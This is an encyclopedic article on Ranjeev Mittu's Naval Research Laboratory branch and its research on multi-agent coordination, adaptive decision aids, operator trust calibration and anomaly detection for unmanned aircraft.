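# Ranjeev Mittu and the Naval Research Laboratory's research on intelligent agents and decision support for command

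## The branch, its head and the problem it studies

Ranjeev Mittu is an engineer at the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory (NRL), which does research for the U.S. Navy and Marine Corps. He has led the NRL branch that builds and tests software to help military commanders make decisions. Since the early 2000s, he and his colleagues have studied teams of cooperating programs, decision aids that adapt to the person using them, and how much operators rely on automation and how much they should.

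The work belongs to command and control, which means directing military forces by gathering information, making decisions, giving orders and following their execution. *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (2024) defines command as making decisions and ordering action with authority, and includes responsibility in it. It defines control as monitoring and influencing that action through direction, feedback and communication. A program that relays orders or plots positions on a map is part of control, but one that recommends which ship to worry about first takes part in command, so it matters a great deal whether the commander can tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

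### A branch of the Information Technology Division

Mittu's branch, Code 5580, is part of NRL's Information Technology Division. Pasquini (2024), in the press release *NRL Researchers Release “Putting AI in the Critical Loop” Book*, traces the division back to the Radio Division, one of the two research divisions NRL had when it opened in 1923. The Radio Division came out of two older naval laboratories, one for radio telegraphy (1908) and one for aircraft radio (1918). The division still works on collecting, transmitting and processing information. The U.S. Naval Research Laboratory's *Information Technology* page lists six branches, and the five besides Mittu's cover artificial intelligence, networks, information operations, high-assurance computing and computational science. The division's funders include the Office of Naval Research, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the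 intelligence agencies and Navy acquisition programs.

For years the branch was called Information Management and Decision Architectures. The U.S. Naval Research Laboratory then described its purpose as more effective "human-machine, human-human, and human-organization systems" that find, process, spread and display information in support of military decisions. The branch is now called Information and Decision Sciences, and its stated purpose is to prototype and develop "adaptive and resilient military decision systems". The name changed between 2018 and May 2024. The old name appears alongside a mention of a 2018 symposium in a biography of Mittu on Abbey's page for *Computational Context*, one of his earlier books, and the new name appears in Pasquini's press release.

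The shift from presenting information well to building systems that take part in the decision was probably smaller than the two mission statements suggest. Laboratories write such statements partly for sponsors, and in 2005, long before the new wording, Mittu's group was already publishing on programs that divide work among themselves.

The branch now works in command and control, logistics, cyber and electronic warfare, the training and selection of personnel, maritime domain awareness (knowing which vessels are in an area and what they are doing), autonomy, and the testing of complex decision systems. In a call for proposals, the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory also lists virtual simulation and mixed reality, for operations and training, first among the branch's research interests.

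An older example of the maritime work is Hansen, Jacobs and colleagues' *Information Domination* (2011), in which meteorologists and oceanographers worked with Mittu and two others from his division to combine weather and ocean forecasts with intelligence to guide ships hunting pirates. Piracy around the Horn of Africa had risen tenfold in 2009 and 2010 from its 2008 level, despite a larger naval effort.

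The last domain on the list is testing, which covers verification (whether the software meets its specification) and validation (whether it does the job its users need). A decision aid can meet its specification and still leave its user worse off if the user follows it at the wrong times.

Outsiders often confuse the branch with the Navy Center for Applied Research in Artificial Intelligence (NCARAI, Code 5510), a separate branch of the same division with its own research program in intelligent, adaptive, interactive and perceptual systems. Much of that program concerns robots, speech and gesture interfaces, and human cognition. The two branches' work overlaps, since the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory also counts decision aids and command and control systems among NCARAI's applications, and researchers from the two branches publish together. Donald Sofge, who leads NCARAI's Distributed Autonomous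 Systems Section, has edited several books with Mittu. Results from Sofge's robotics group belong to NCARAI, even when they appear in a book Mittu co-edited.

### Mittu's post and training

Mittu earned a master's degree in electrical engineering from Johns Hopkins University in 1995. His biography in Lawless, Mittu and colleagues' *Bi-directionality in Human-AI Collaborative Systems* (2025) lists his expertise as multi-agent systems, human-systems integration (fitting machines and procedures to the people who use them), artificial intelligence, machine learning, data mining and pattern recognition. A software agent is a program that senses its surroundings, pursues a goal and acts without step-by-step instruction. In a multi-agent system, several agents coordinate to reach goals, usually by exchanging messages. According to the older biography on Abbey's page, Mittu also ran the branch's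 Intelligent Decision Support Section before the branch changed its name.

The July 2025 biography lists Mittu as head of the branch. It is unclear whether he still held the post in late 2026. In Lawless, Brambilla and Russell's *Orchestrating Synthesized Human and AI-Agentic Workflows* (2026), William Lawless, a professor of mathematics and psychology at Paine College and Mittu's most frequent co-editor, thanks him for "many years of support and leadership" and lists him as an editor of a book then in preparation. That book came out in October 2026 as *Generative AI Risks and Benefits within Human-Machine Teams*, with only Lawless and Brambilla as editors. Neither publication gives Mittu's job title, and he could have left the book for reasons unrelated to his post.

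### When to follow the machine

Captain Randy Cruz, who commands NRL, told defense-industry leaders in June 2026 that the laboratory needs partners to help the military reach what he called "decision superiority". The Washington Times (2026) reported the remark in a story about forces that have the latest equipment but more information than they can make sense of. Software that filters and ranks this information is the obvious remedy, but it creates another problem.

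Suppose a warship is crossing a busy strait with forty vessels on its screen, and the officer on watch has time to look closely at five. A decision support system could rank all forty by the threat they pose. Inside it, one software agent might follow radar tracks, another might compare each ship's broadcast identity with a registry, and a third might merge the results into a list. Such systems gather information, filter it or recommend actions, but leave the decision to a person.

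An officer over-relies on the aid if it wrongly ranks a small, fast boat near the bottom of the list and the officer follows the ranking, letting the boat get close before anyone looks. If the aid correctly puts a similar boat at the top but the officer, tired of false alarms, ignores it, that is under-reliance. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a 2021 review by Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, uses the older terms misuse and disuse for what follows when people trust automation too much or too little.

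Trust calibration is the match between how far a person relies on a system and how reliable the system is. This match has to hold in each situation as well as overall. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the aid judges 98 vessels in 100 correctly in open water but only 60 in 100 among fishing fleets. The officer working alone gets 80 in 100 right in both places, and half the vessels turn up in each.

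- An officer who always follows the aid is right about 79 vessels in 100, the average of 98 and 60.
- An officer who never follows it is right about 80.
- An officer who follows it in open water and sets it aside among the fishing boats is right about 89, the average of 98 and 80.
- An officer who does the reverse is right about 70.

The last two officers each rely on the aid for half the vessels, yet they end up 19 points apart. To show whether people were well calibrated, a study therefore has to report when they accepted a recommendation and whether it was right, as well as how often they accepted one. A single bad outcome proves little, because an officer may have had good reason to follow an aid that is right 98 times in 100, even if it was wrong that time. Overlooking an attacker also does far more harm than taking a second look at a ferry, so a vessel ranked at the top can be worth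 checking even when the aid is mediocre.

An officer may know when to trust the aid without knowing why it ranked the boats as it did, for example after keeping a tally for a month and noticing that it does badly among fishing boats. Another officer may know that the ranking weighs speed, heading and distance, and still follow it on a day when the radar is misreading speed. An explanation can even do harm if it is equally persuasive whether the ranking is right or wrong, because it then makes officers rely on the aid more in both cases.

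Understanding how a decision aid works is useful when its record of past performance is not enough to judge it by. That record is a guide only to similar situations, and a navy may go years without meeting the situation for which it bought the aid. Feedback is also poor, because if a vessel ranked as a high threat turns away, nobody may ever learn whether it was one. An officer who understands that the ranking relies on the identity a vessel reports has some chance of seeing, on the first day of a conflict, that an enemy can broadcast a false one.

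Trust also differs from reliance. Kohn and colleagues define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does. Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so they infer it from questionnaires, behavior or physiological signals, which may disagree. The officer may rate the aid highly on a questionnaire and still check every vessel by hand. Kohn and colleagues complain that many experimenters write their own questionnaires without validating them, and that a single score is often used to measure several different things: how able the system seems, how trusting the person is by temperament, and how risky the situation looks. Temperament matters less as people gain experience with the system, so a short laboratory session may partly measure the temperament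 they arrived with.

The watch officer exercises supervisory control, in which a person monitors automated systems and steps in when needed. A pilot watching an autopilot does the same, as does one operator overseeing several unmanned vehicles. The later NRL writing is more about human-machine teams, in which people and partly autonomous machines depend on one another to do a task. Kohn and colleagues distinguish supervisory control from teaming and cite experimental evidence that they differ, so findings about a lone operator and a warning display may not apply to teams.

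This is in tension with the branch's own mission, because an officer can learn an aid's weak spots only if they stay the same for a while. An adaptive aid, which changes what it offers as the user or the situation changes, may lose some weak spots and acquire others, leaving last month's tally out of date. Adaptation may still be useful if the aid improves faster than the officer's knowledge of it becomes outdated. Testing that requires experiments, and it is a harder question than whether an adaptive aid outperforms a fixed one.

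### The public record

Outsiders can learn about the branch's research only from conference papers, technical reports, edited books and press releases. The *Ranjeev Mittu* page in dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, has 29 entries from 2003 to 2021: eighteen conference papers, four journal articles, four book chapters and three edited volumes. The page is far from complete. According to his 2025 biography, he has written or helped to edit eleven books. His publications cover a wider range of subjects than the mission statement suggests, including two papers on hospital monitoring, one of them about false heart alarms.

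Mittu is first author on five of the 29 papers and Lawless on seven. Myriam Abramson, a colleague in the Information Technology Division, is first author on four, most of them about how agents learn to coordinate. Author order is a rough guide, since some lists are alphabetical. Still, credit for most of the studies belongs to the people who led them. Mittu was often a co-author, an editor or the head of the group, and it is seldom clear from the papers who did what.

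Some kinds of evidence are more relevant to the watch officer than others. Computer simulations of agent teams can show whether the programs coordinate under conditions the researchers chose, but they usually include no officer. Models of users and experiments with operators come closest to the question of calibration. Theory and expert argument, which fill most of the edited books, can help clarify the question or expose a bad assumption, but they cannot measure how anyone behaves on watch. The books are also not Navy policy. Mittu's 2025 biography carries a notice that the views in the volume do not necessarily represent those of the Navy or the Department of Defense.

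The largest gap concerns how the division's work is used. Its program runs from basic research through demonstrations and prototypes to software updates for systems already in service, and Pasquini writes that autonomous and semi-autonomous systems throughout the Navy already help its personnel make sense of complex battlefields. Public papers come mostly from the research end, and they may not show which aids reached a ship, how crews used them there, or what went wrong. When a prototype stops appearing in papers after a year or two, the Navy may have abandoned it or may have put it into a system that nobody is free to publish about.

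## Simulations of software agents working as a team

Mittu's early work with software agents aimed to let different organizations' systems exchange data. Military coalitions often form quickly, and each partner brings its own software. The Coalition Agents Experiment (CoAX), an international project under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, used agents to connect such systems, including older ones already in military service. The article *Coalition Agents Experiment* describes the project's aim as showing that multi-agent systems are an effective way to handle problems this complex.

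The partners demonstrated their work at the Navy Warfare Development Command in late October 2002, in a scenario set in the imaginary country of Binni. NRL provided a stand-in for a command and control system, which received data from other partners' agents. According to Mittu's poster *NRL Coalition Agents Experimentation Participation* (2002), agents from the University of Maryland predicted tracks, one from the University of Texas fused data, and agents from the British defense company QinetiQ raised alerts. They all communicated through the CoABS grid, a software layer on which agents could register and find one another.

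The demonstration followed a six-part script, CoAX's *Binni 2002 (30-MONTH) Narrator's Script* (2002). The demonstration showed that the partners could connect these programs and run them through a story the partners had chosen. Mittu's poster lists the connections as its results. It reports no times or error rates, and it does not compare an officer who received the agents' alerts with one who did not.

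Mittu and Robert Ross, who had taken part in CoAX for the University of Maryland, then turned to the Navy's own command system, GCCS-M (the maritime version of the Global Command and Control System). dblp lists their 2003 paper, *Building upon the Coalitions Agent Experiment (COAX)*, on bringing multimedia information into GCCS-M with an agent platform called IMPACT. The University of Maryland's *The IMPACT Project* page describes tools for building agents on top of existing software, along with servers that help agents find and understand one another. Such an agent lets an old program exchange data with new ones without a rewrite, which is attractive to a navy that cannot replace its command software all at once. But connecting the systems does not show whether a photograph next to a ship's track would help a watch officer or just be one more thing to look at.

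### Catching prey over a bad network

One plan on Mittu's poster was to apply models of teamwork to mobile ad hoc networks, which are wireless networks that moving nodes form among themselves, without fixed infrastructure. For example, a Marine unit's radios might pass on one another's messages as the unit moves through a town. By 2005 Mittu was working on this with Myriam Abramson and two NRL network researchers, Joseph Macker and William Chao. That year, Macker, Chao and colleagues pointed out in *Multi-Agent Systems in Mobile Ad hoc Networks* that earlier work on agent teams had assumed reliable wired networks. On the battlefield, links come and go, and every message uses scarce radio capacity.

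They tested their agents in a pursuit game, a standard exercise in research on agent teamwork. Predators and prey move around a grid, and the predators catch a prey only when four of them take up four different positions around it. The predators therefore have to decide which of them does which part of the joint task, a problem known as role allocation.

Abramson, Mittu and Berger (2007) formalize the problem of allocating roles to agents in their workshop slides, *Coordination Challenges and Issues in Stability, Security, Transition and Reconstruction*. There are as many agents as roles. Role j has utility aᵢⱼ to agent i and priority wⱼ in the overall task. The best allocation gives each agent a different role and maximizes the sum of aᵢⱼ × wⱼ over the chosen pairs.

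Take two predators, A and B, with two posts to fill, one north and one south of the prey. If both posts have the same priority and the only thing that matters is how far the predators have to travel, the best allocation is the one with the smallest total distance. These distances are invented:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 9 |

If A takes its nearest post, it travels a distance of 1 north and B has to travel 9 south, for a total of 10. If A goes south instead, each travels 2, for a total of 4.

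The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds this answer without trying every combination. It first subtracts the smallest number in each row from the whole row, leaving A with 0 and 1 and B with 0 and 7. It then does the same with the columns, leaving A with 0 and 0 and B with 0 and 6. Every allocation uses one number from each row and one from each column, so these subtractions lower every allocation's total equally and don't change which is best. An allocation of only zeros must therefore have the lowest total, and the only one here sends A south and B north. Larger tables can need further rounds of adjustment, but the method remains practical. Twenty agents can fill twenty roles in about 2.4 quintillion ways, while the algorithm's work grows only roughly with the cube of the number of agents.

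The NRL researchers compared three ways for a team to allocate roles without a leader. In distributed constraint optimization, agents send their neighbors what they know about their surroundings, and each agent then independently runs the Hungarian algorithm on the whole problem. If they all have the same data, they compute the same allocation, barring ties, and each takes the role assigned to it.

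The Distributed Stochastic Algorithm and Simple Distributed Improvement need less communication. Agents tell one another only about role switches, and each improves its own choice using local, statistical rules. In the usual version of the stochastic algorithm, an agent that could do better by switching does so only with a certain probability, because two agents that always switched together would keep colliding. Suppose A and B are both heading north and each switches with a probability of one half. Half the time, exactly one turns south, which ends the conflict. But if only B turns, the pair ends up with the allocation that has a cost of 10, and neither agent can improve it alone because whichever moved would end up at the other's post.

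Sharing data avoids that problem but can fail when the agents' data differ. Suppose A has an outdated report that places B 9 from north and 2 from south, while B has the correct distances. By A's figures, the total distance is 3 if A goes north and B goes south, and 11 if they swap, so A goes north. By B's figures, the best allocation has a total distance of 4 and puts B in the north. Both agents run the algorithm correctly, but both go north, and the prey can escape to the south.

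The group first ran the game in RePast, a program for simulating many agents at once, where they dropped some messages and limited how far the rest could travel. Macker and colleagues report that sharing state clearly outperformed the two local methods, even at high loss rates and as the number of agents grew. This may be because agents can keep sending fresh reports of their surroundings, so the next report makes up for a lost one, whereas an agent that misses the news of a role switch may act on the old role for much longer. The published accounts do not test that explanation.

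According to the 2007 slides, four prey moved on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Agents could sense up to 2 cells away and communicate up to 13 cells away. The scores are averages over 100 runs, for 10, 15 and 20 agents. These settings probably helped the sharing method, because agents that sense so little learn most of what they know from messages. With a longer sensing range, the gap might have been smaller.

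The results are given only as plots, with no table of scores. The plots show which method performed best, but "high" loss is not quantified, so it is impossible to say at what point, if any, a team would do better to stop sharing and switch to local rules. In 2007 Abramson and colleagues still wrote that "additional experiments are needed".

### How the researchers scored coordination

The plots show a score for coordination quality. Nobody can observe coordination directly, so the researchers inferred it from how well the team did its task. They combined goals achieved (g), resources spent (r) and failures or conflicts (f) in a harmonic mean:

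Q = 3grf / (gr + rf + fg)

This measure rewards good teamwork only if r and f are scored so that higher is better, for instance as the share of resources saved and the share of collisions avoided. Because it is a harmonic mean, one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Invented scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, for example, have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25. A team that catches every prey but keeps colliding therefore gets a poor score, which makes sense if the predators stand for aircraft.

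The drawback is that two teams can get the same score for different reasons, one because it let prey escape and the other because it wasted messages, and the difference would matter to a commander. The workshop paper by Abramson, Mittu and Berger that goes with the slides describes the three parts as "appropriately weighted" but doesn't give the weights. Macker and colleagues describe quality as depending on both messages and collisions, so the sharing method's extra traffic should already count against it, but how much depends on those weights.

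### The price of sharing

The researchers programmed the RePast simulation to lose some messages. On a real radio network, a team's own messages can cause losses, because too many sent at once will collide or wait in queues. A method that wins by communicating more could therefore do well in the simple simulation but overload a real network.

To address this, the group next moved the game to an emulator that ran working network code, including a routing protocol that recalculated paths as the agents moved, and to a detailed network simulator called ns-2. The same agent software could run in both. Contention and congestion now came from the modeled network rather than a chosen loss rate. Macker and colleagues call these results early and again give them as plots, but the method based on the Hungarian algorithm still performed best.

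They also looked for a way to share reports with less network traffic. If seven agents each send a report separately to the other six, the network delivers 42 messages per round, and with 20 agents it delivers 380. With multicast, each agent sends its report once and selected nodes relay it to the group, so a round takes 7 or 20 original messages plus the relays. The NRL group compared its own multicast protocol, Simplified Multicast Forwarding, with P2PS, a peer-to-peer layer that sent each message to one recipient at a time. With seven agents, two prey and a scout, all moving, multicast produced clearly less traffic.

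The reduction in traffic is shown only as a gap between two curves, and some of it may not come from multicast, since P2PS also helped agents discover one another's services, which creates its own traffic. The comparison measured network load, not how many prey the team caught. Still, basic arithmetic shows that multicast's advantage grows with the size of the team, and this is probably the project's most directly useful result for a network engineer.

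Tokens can also prevent two agents from taking the same post, without requiring the agents to share everything. *Token Approach for Role Allocation in Extreme Teams*, from another group, represents each role as a token and uses probabilistic information about the team to guide the search for a good allocation. If only the holder of the "north" token may go north, A and B cannot both go there, even if their reports are outdated. But if the token is lost on a bad link, no agent can fill that role. The NRL comparison did not include this method.

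The first studies also did not separate a team's loss of messages from its loss of knowledge. A team may lose ten messages that repeat old news without harm, but losing a single message can send two predators to the same side. *A study of Multiagent System operation within dynamic ad hoc networks* (Dean, Macker and Chao, 2008), written without Mittu, came closer to separating them by comparing how well a team did its task with how much knowledge it had lost through network disruption. Its agents kept explicit beliefs, goals and intended plans, so researchers could examine what an agent had wrong as well as what it had failed to receive.

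### Agents that stand in for a person

The sharing method recalculates the allocation as new reports come in, so a prey that moves by one cell may be enough to make two predators swap positions. Software can handle such frequent changes better than a person, who cannot cope with a job that changes every few seconds. Abramson, Chao and Mittu (2006), in *Training Coordination Proxy Agents*, worked on this problem with proxy agents, which coordinate with the rest of a team on behalf of a human user. They write that handing over coordination can improve the team's result but overload the user with switches between subtasks. A good proxy has to keep its role stable enough for its user while still detecting when a much better role becomes available.

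Abramson's later chapter *Training Coordination Proxy Agents Using Reinforcement Learning* uses road traffic as an example. Drivers differ in how readily they change lanes, and a truck driver may prefer a slower route that goes past favorite stops. A proxy would learn such preferences through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favor those with good outcomes. Examples from the user would guide which actions it tries. The proxy would also have to know when to ask for help, when to ask for more information and when to just inform the user of a decision. Abramson argues that a proxy must do more than learn its user's preferences, because one user's preferences can conflict with another's and spoil the joint result. As long as that happens, the proxy should keep training and suggest alternatives.

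This is the closest the agent studies came to examining the relationship between a commander and an aid. However, the experiments used the pursuit game, with simulated patterns of behavior in place of users. Simulation is an easy way to check that the learning works for different kinds of users. But the researchers wrote the patterns themselves, and a simulated user does not get tired or irritated, or fail to notice that the proxy has learned the wrong lesson. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about trust calibration.

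### From the grid to relief work and aircraft

In the 2007 workshop paper, Abramson, Mittu and Jean Berger of Canada's defense research agency examined what coordination would require in two real settings. They reported no experiment of their own. The first setting is stability operations, in which military forces help restore security and essential services. In one scenario, a tsunami has hit an island nation in the western Pacific. The U.S. Navy leads a task force with ships from countries including Australia, Japan, China and India, while the host nation, the World Bank and the Red Cross help manage the distribution of supplies. In another, the U.S. Army leads humanitarian assistance after a drought in sub-Saharan Africa, alongside the United Nations and Doctors Without Borders.

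According to the slides, coordination in such operations is usually voluntary, and directing people rarely works. Relief agencies want donors to see their good work, and admitting that another agency could do a job better is a low priority for them. Military forces may withhold information for security reasons while still wanting it from others.

All of this undercuts the method that won the pursuit game. The predators share one goal, report truthfully and accept the roles the algorithm assigns. A relief agency might have a perfect connection and still choose not to say where its trucks are. It might also reject the utilities in the formula, because sending its trucks where nobody will photograph them harms the agency without harming the operation. More reliable networks would not fix either problem. The slides accordingly present a much simpler tool than a team of agents, a website called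 ShareInfoForPeople where people post disaster reports, images and events on a map, write wikis and look up experts.

An earlier paper, *Coordination in Disaster Management and Response* (Abramson, Chao and Macker, with Mittu, 2006), tried to cover both routine preparation and the emergency itself. It lists three levels of coordination for when conditions change slowly: infrastructure, monitoring tools, and services for sharing information. It adds a fourth level because emergencies are unpredictable. The 2007 paper gives a less hopeful assessment, that a unified approach "remains elusive".

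The other setting, teams of unmanned aircraft, fits the game much better. The aircraft can have one owner and one goal, and choosing which of them watches which target is a role allocation problem. The paper argues for letting them coordinate themselves because human operators would find it difficult to control large teams. This claim about people is plausible, but the simulations did not test it. An officer who cannot direct twenty aircraft may also be unable to supervise twenty that direct themselves, or to notice in time that two of them are working from different data.

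Abramson and colleagues also doubt that any fixed method will suit all conditions. They want systems to learn which coordination method works in which conditions, and to choose between central and distributed control at run time. This improvement would be easy to test in the pursuit game, but in an operation the supervisor would also have to keep track of which type of control the team was using. Changing the plan is the right way to correct a centrally planned team, but it may have no effect on a team whose members each follow local rules.

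An enemy who jams radios or forges reports would make this harder. The prey in the game does neither, but the example with A and B shows how much one false position could achieve. The 2007 paper criticizes the lack of a dedicated "red team", a group that plays the adversary, to study how opponents might use camouflage and deception against the military's networked sensors. It suggests modeling such opponents with game theory.

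Later pursuit research has improved performance without solving the problem of supervision. Grupen, Lee and Selman (2022), in *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, trained pursuers that influence one another through their positions. These pursuers succeeded even at half the speed of their target, while the best competing method failed at 80 percent of the target's speed. This impressive result could be very useful on a battlefield where it is better to send few radio messages. But an operator can read a log of messages, and would find it much harder to tell from aircraft movements what one aircraft has signaled to another.

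The NRL results are decent evidence that sharing state helps a team of programs fill its roles when the network is poor. In command, someone also has to decide which targets to pursue, and whether to pursue any. In the simulations, the researchers made these decisions before the game began by setting the priorities, wⱼ, in the formula. If a commander gave the wrong target the highest priority, better coordination would only get the team to that target sooner.

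A person could have taken part in the pursuit game. The NRL test system had a channel for feeding the agents information from their surroundings, and Macker and colleagues mention human input as one use for it. The simulation also holds every agent's true position, so the researchers could have shown an operator a series of allocations, some computed from outdated reports, and counted how often the operator overrode the right ones. The published pursuit studies report no such trial.

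## Models of users and experiments with operators

*Towards a Context-Aware Proactive Decision Support Framework* (Newsom, Mittu and colleagues, 2013) had a wider aim than Abramson's proxy agents, which had to learn one person's preferences in one joint task. Proactive decision support anticipates what the user will need and offers it unasked. The Office of Naval Research's *Command Decision Making (CDM)* page describes such tools as sensitive to the user's mission and task, which lets them supply relevant information at the right time. To do this, a tool needs some representation of the user's context: the mission, the task, the situation and the user's recent actions.

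### Inferring what the user is doing

A later chapter, Newsom and colleagues' *Modeling User Behaviors to Enable Context-Aware Proactive Decision Support* (2016), outlines a design based on the OZONE Widget Framework, a web platform on which analysts arrange small applications side by side. A "context container" would surround an application and observe how the analyst uses it. For the watch officer with forty vessels on the screen, it would work roughly like this:

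1. The container records what the officer does, such as which vessels they open and which filters they set.
2. From these actions, and from what they suggest about the officer's intent, the software infers one of four modes of work: strategic, tactical, opportunistic or random.
3. When the officer moves from one mode to another, the display changes to show data and analysis that suit the new mode and the direction of the shift.
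4. The container records how the officer responds to the new display, and uses this to estimate how they judge the value, risk and uncertainty of the information.

The second step is the hard one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the officer spends 20 minutes in 100 on strategic work and the rest on tactical work. They look up a vessel's old routes in 60 percent of strategic minutes but only 10 percent of tactical ones. That makes 12 strategic minutes with a lookup and 8 tactical ones, so after a single lookup, the probability that the officer is doing strategic work is only 60 percent. An aid that changed the display at that point would be wrong four times in ten. If the mode has not changed and the two lookups are otherwise independent, a second lookup in the next minute would raise the probability to 90 percent, but by then the officer would have spent two minutes with the wrong display.

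In 2016 the architecture was still conceptual, and the link between behavior and mode was a hypothesis. The chapter's first concrete example concerns a different problem, authenticating people from the way they browse the web, on which Abramson had published with David Aha of NCARAI. Authentication works best with habits that stay the same whatever the person is working on, while the container depends on behavior that changes with the work. Successful authentication would therefore show that browsing records carry information about people, but not that software can tell four modes of work apart.

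The other examples cover cyber security, data analysis and the supervision of several autonomous systems. In the data analysis example, software captures how expert analysts explore data. A recommender then suggests standard operations to specialists in other fields, choosing ones that are new to them but fit their goals.

### When the aid chooses what the user sees

An aid that selects what its user sees also limits what the user can check. Suppose the software wrongly classifies the officer's work as strategic and replaces a small, fast boat on the screen with a map of shipping routes. Because the officer can no longer open the boat, the container records another minute without interest in small boats, which looks like evidence that the change was right. With a fixed ranking, a bad recommendation at least stays on the list, where the officer can find it.

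Designers could keep the full list one click away, or have the aid occasionally show items it would normally leave out and record whether the officer uses them. The second method would give the aid better data, but the officer would have to spend some of the attention the aid is supposed to save. The recommender in the data analysis example carries less of this risk, because it adds options the user would not have thought of and need not hide anything.

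Researchers could test fairly easily how serious the problem is. They could give some officers an adaptive display and others a fixed one, make the software infer the wrong mode a few times, and count how many officers in each group found the vessel that mattered. Measuring average speed on ordinary tasks would not be enough, because an aid can save time on most days by hiding things that are usually irrelevant.

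### A model of the machine

To rely on a machine to the right degree, an operator also has to know when it is in trouble. *Towards Modeling the Behavior of Autonomous Systems and Humans for Trusted Operations* (Gu, Mittu and colleagues, 2014) considered both the operator and the machine. Gavin Taylor of the U.S. Naval Academy wrote a later version with Mittu, Ciara Sibley and Joseph Coyne of NRL, which appeared under the same title as a chapter in *Robust Intelligence and Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Mittu, Sofge and colleagues, 2016). Despite the title, Taylor and his colleagues model only the machine in this chapter. They describe modeling human capabilities and limitations as equally important, but leave it for later.

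The chapter is about detecting anomalies, which it defines as deviations that keep the mission from reaching its goals in the current context. It does not count every statistical outlier, because operators learn to ignore a system that gives too many false alerts. Rocking, for example, may be normal for an aircraft in a high wind but a sign of a fault in calm air.

One of their two methods describes an aircraft's motion with twelve numbers: three for position, three for orientation, and the rates at which these six change. Ordinary distances do not work well for these numbers. For example, headings of 359 and 1 degree are only 2 degrees apart, but subtracting them gives 358. They therefore use a manifold, a curved mathematical space with its own measure of distance. They would draw a zone of normal behavior around the planned path and make it smaller in good weather than in bad. They propose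 this method but do not test it.

The other method comes from reinforcement learning, and they do illustrate it with data. Each state of the aircraft, s, gets a reward R(s), which is high if things are going well. The value of a state, V(s), is the reward now plus the rewards to be expected later, with later ones counting for less:

V(s) = R(s) + γ × maxₐ E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, E is the average over possible outcomes, maxₐ means choosing the best action, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. A low value indicates a likely failure. A supervisor of several aircraft could take in one such number for each more easily than dozens of instrument readings.

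In practice, software can only estimate V. The Bellman error measures how far a single step departed from the estimate:

Bellman error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

In an invented example, γ is 0.9, the current value is 10 and the reward is 1. If the next state is also worth 10, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. If the aircraft swings off course and the next state is worth only 4, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 4 − 10 = −5.4, which could set off an alarm.

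A large error can mean that the estimate was bad, that the pilot or autopilot chose a poor action, or that something unexpected happened, such as a mechanical failure. Each calls for a different response, but the supervisor cannot tell from the error alone which one occurred. An alarm also has to account for the error's sign, because a helpful tailwind produces an error too.

### From a bicycle to an aircraft

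Taylor and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated bicycle, a common test problem in reinforcement learning. In the run they describe, the Bellman error stayed very low until shortly before the bicycle began to fall, and it rose well before the bicycle collapsed, which would have given a supervisor some warning.

They then used records from the TigerShark, an unmanned surveillance aircraft with a 22-foot wingspan. The data covered 1,267 landing attempts by human pilots and the autopilot, with about 6.2 million samples of 192 sensor readings each. The reward depended on how well the aircraft kept to the glide slope and the center line and how far it rolled to the side. It included extra penalties for rolling too far or leaving the center third of the runway, either of which should have led the pilot to abort the landing.

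The researchers estimated a value function from 2,000 randomly chosen samples and applied it to two flights. In one, the aircraft swung too wide and banked steeply to recover, and the pilot landed although the rules called for aborting. The Bellman error spiked one time step before the value began to drop. It showed no significant spikes in the other flight, which went well.

This is a useful illustration but weak evidence for an early warning. The error at each step includes the value of the next state, so a sudden drop in value shows up in the error one step earlier on the plot. But the computer can't calculate that error until the next state arrives, so the apparent lead comes from the formula and gives the operator no extra time.

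The length of a step is also unclear. The chapter gives a rate of one sample per second, but at that rate, 6.2 million samples over 1,267 attempts would be about 82 minutes per attempt. Either the recordings include much more than the landing or the stated rate is wrong.

Two flights are also too few to show how often the alarm would sound falsely. The obvious next step would have been to set a threshold, apply it to the other landings, and count the missed failures and false alarms. The test should also have included a simpler alarm that sounds whenever the aircraft leaves the center third of the runway or rolls too far. The reward already penalizes both, so on the bad flight the elaborate alarm may have detected little that the simple one would have missed. The elaborate alarm might be more useful for slow faults that never cross a fixed limit, a use the authors call promising but do not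 test.

Their way of estimating value could also help an operator understand the alarm. It adds up weighted features of the aircraft's state and limits the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. The features that keep a nonzero weight are those that best predict future rewards. A display could name these features next to the warning, so that the operator sees, for example, a problem with the glide slope instead of just a falling number. The chapter has no experiment with operators, so it doesn't show whether they would then make better decisions.

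Taylor and colleagues set out a research plan in what they call a "position paper". They want software to capture how users look for information, infer which decision those users are making, detect when that decision changes, and take account of workload, fatigue and experience. One part of the plan would go beyond offering information by modeling normal decision-making in a given context, flagging departures from it, and finding ways to "proactively induce the correct decision trajectory".

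That might help a tired officer who has skipped a routine check. In a new situation, though, the right decision may not appear in the model's data, and the software would then steer the officer away from it. The officer would also find this harder to notice, because the same software would choose the information they use to judge its advice.

The book that Mittu and colleagues edited has a chapter by Michael Floyd, Michael Drinkwater and Aha in which a robot estimates a person's trust in it from factors such as its own performance. The robot changes its behavior when the estimate is low, and in simulation it learned suitable behavior more efficiently this way than by random learning. The work, from NCARAI and the company Knexus Research, solves only part of the problem, because a robot that always tries to raise trust will do so even when its operator already trusts it too much.

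### Experiments with people

Sibley and Coyne have also run experiments with human participants. Both wrote the trust chapter with Mittu, but journal records list them under NRL without naming a branch, so it is uncertain whether these studies belong to his branch.

For such research, NRL built the Supervisory Control Operations User Testbed (SCOUT), a simulation in which a person manages several unmanned vehicles. In early work with SCOUT, researchers looked at ways to measure operators' workload and awareness of the situation. They also developed an algorithm to score operators' decisions and a method to adapt recommendations to how much risk an operator wants to take.

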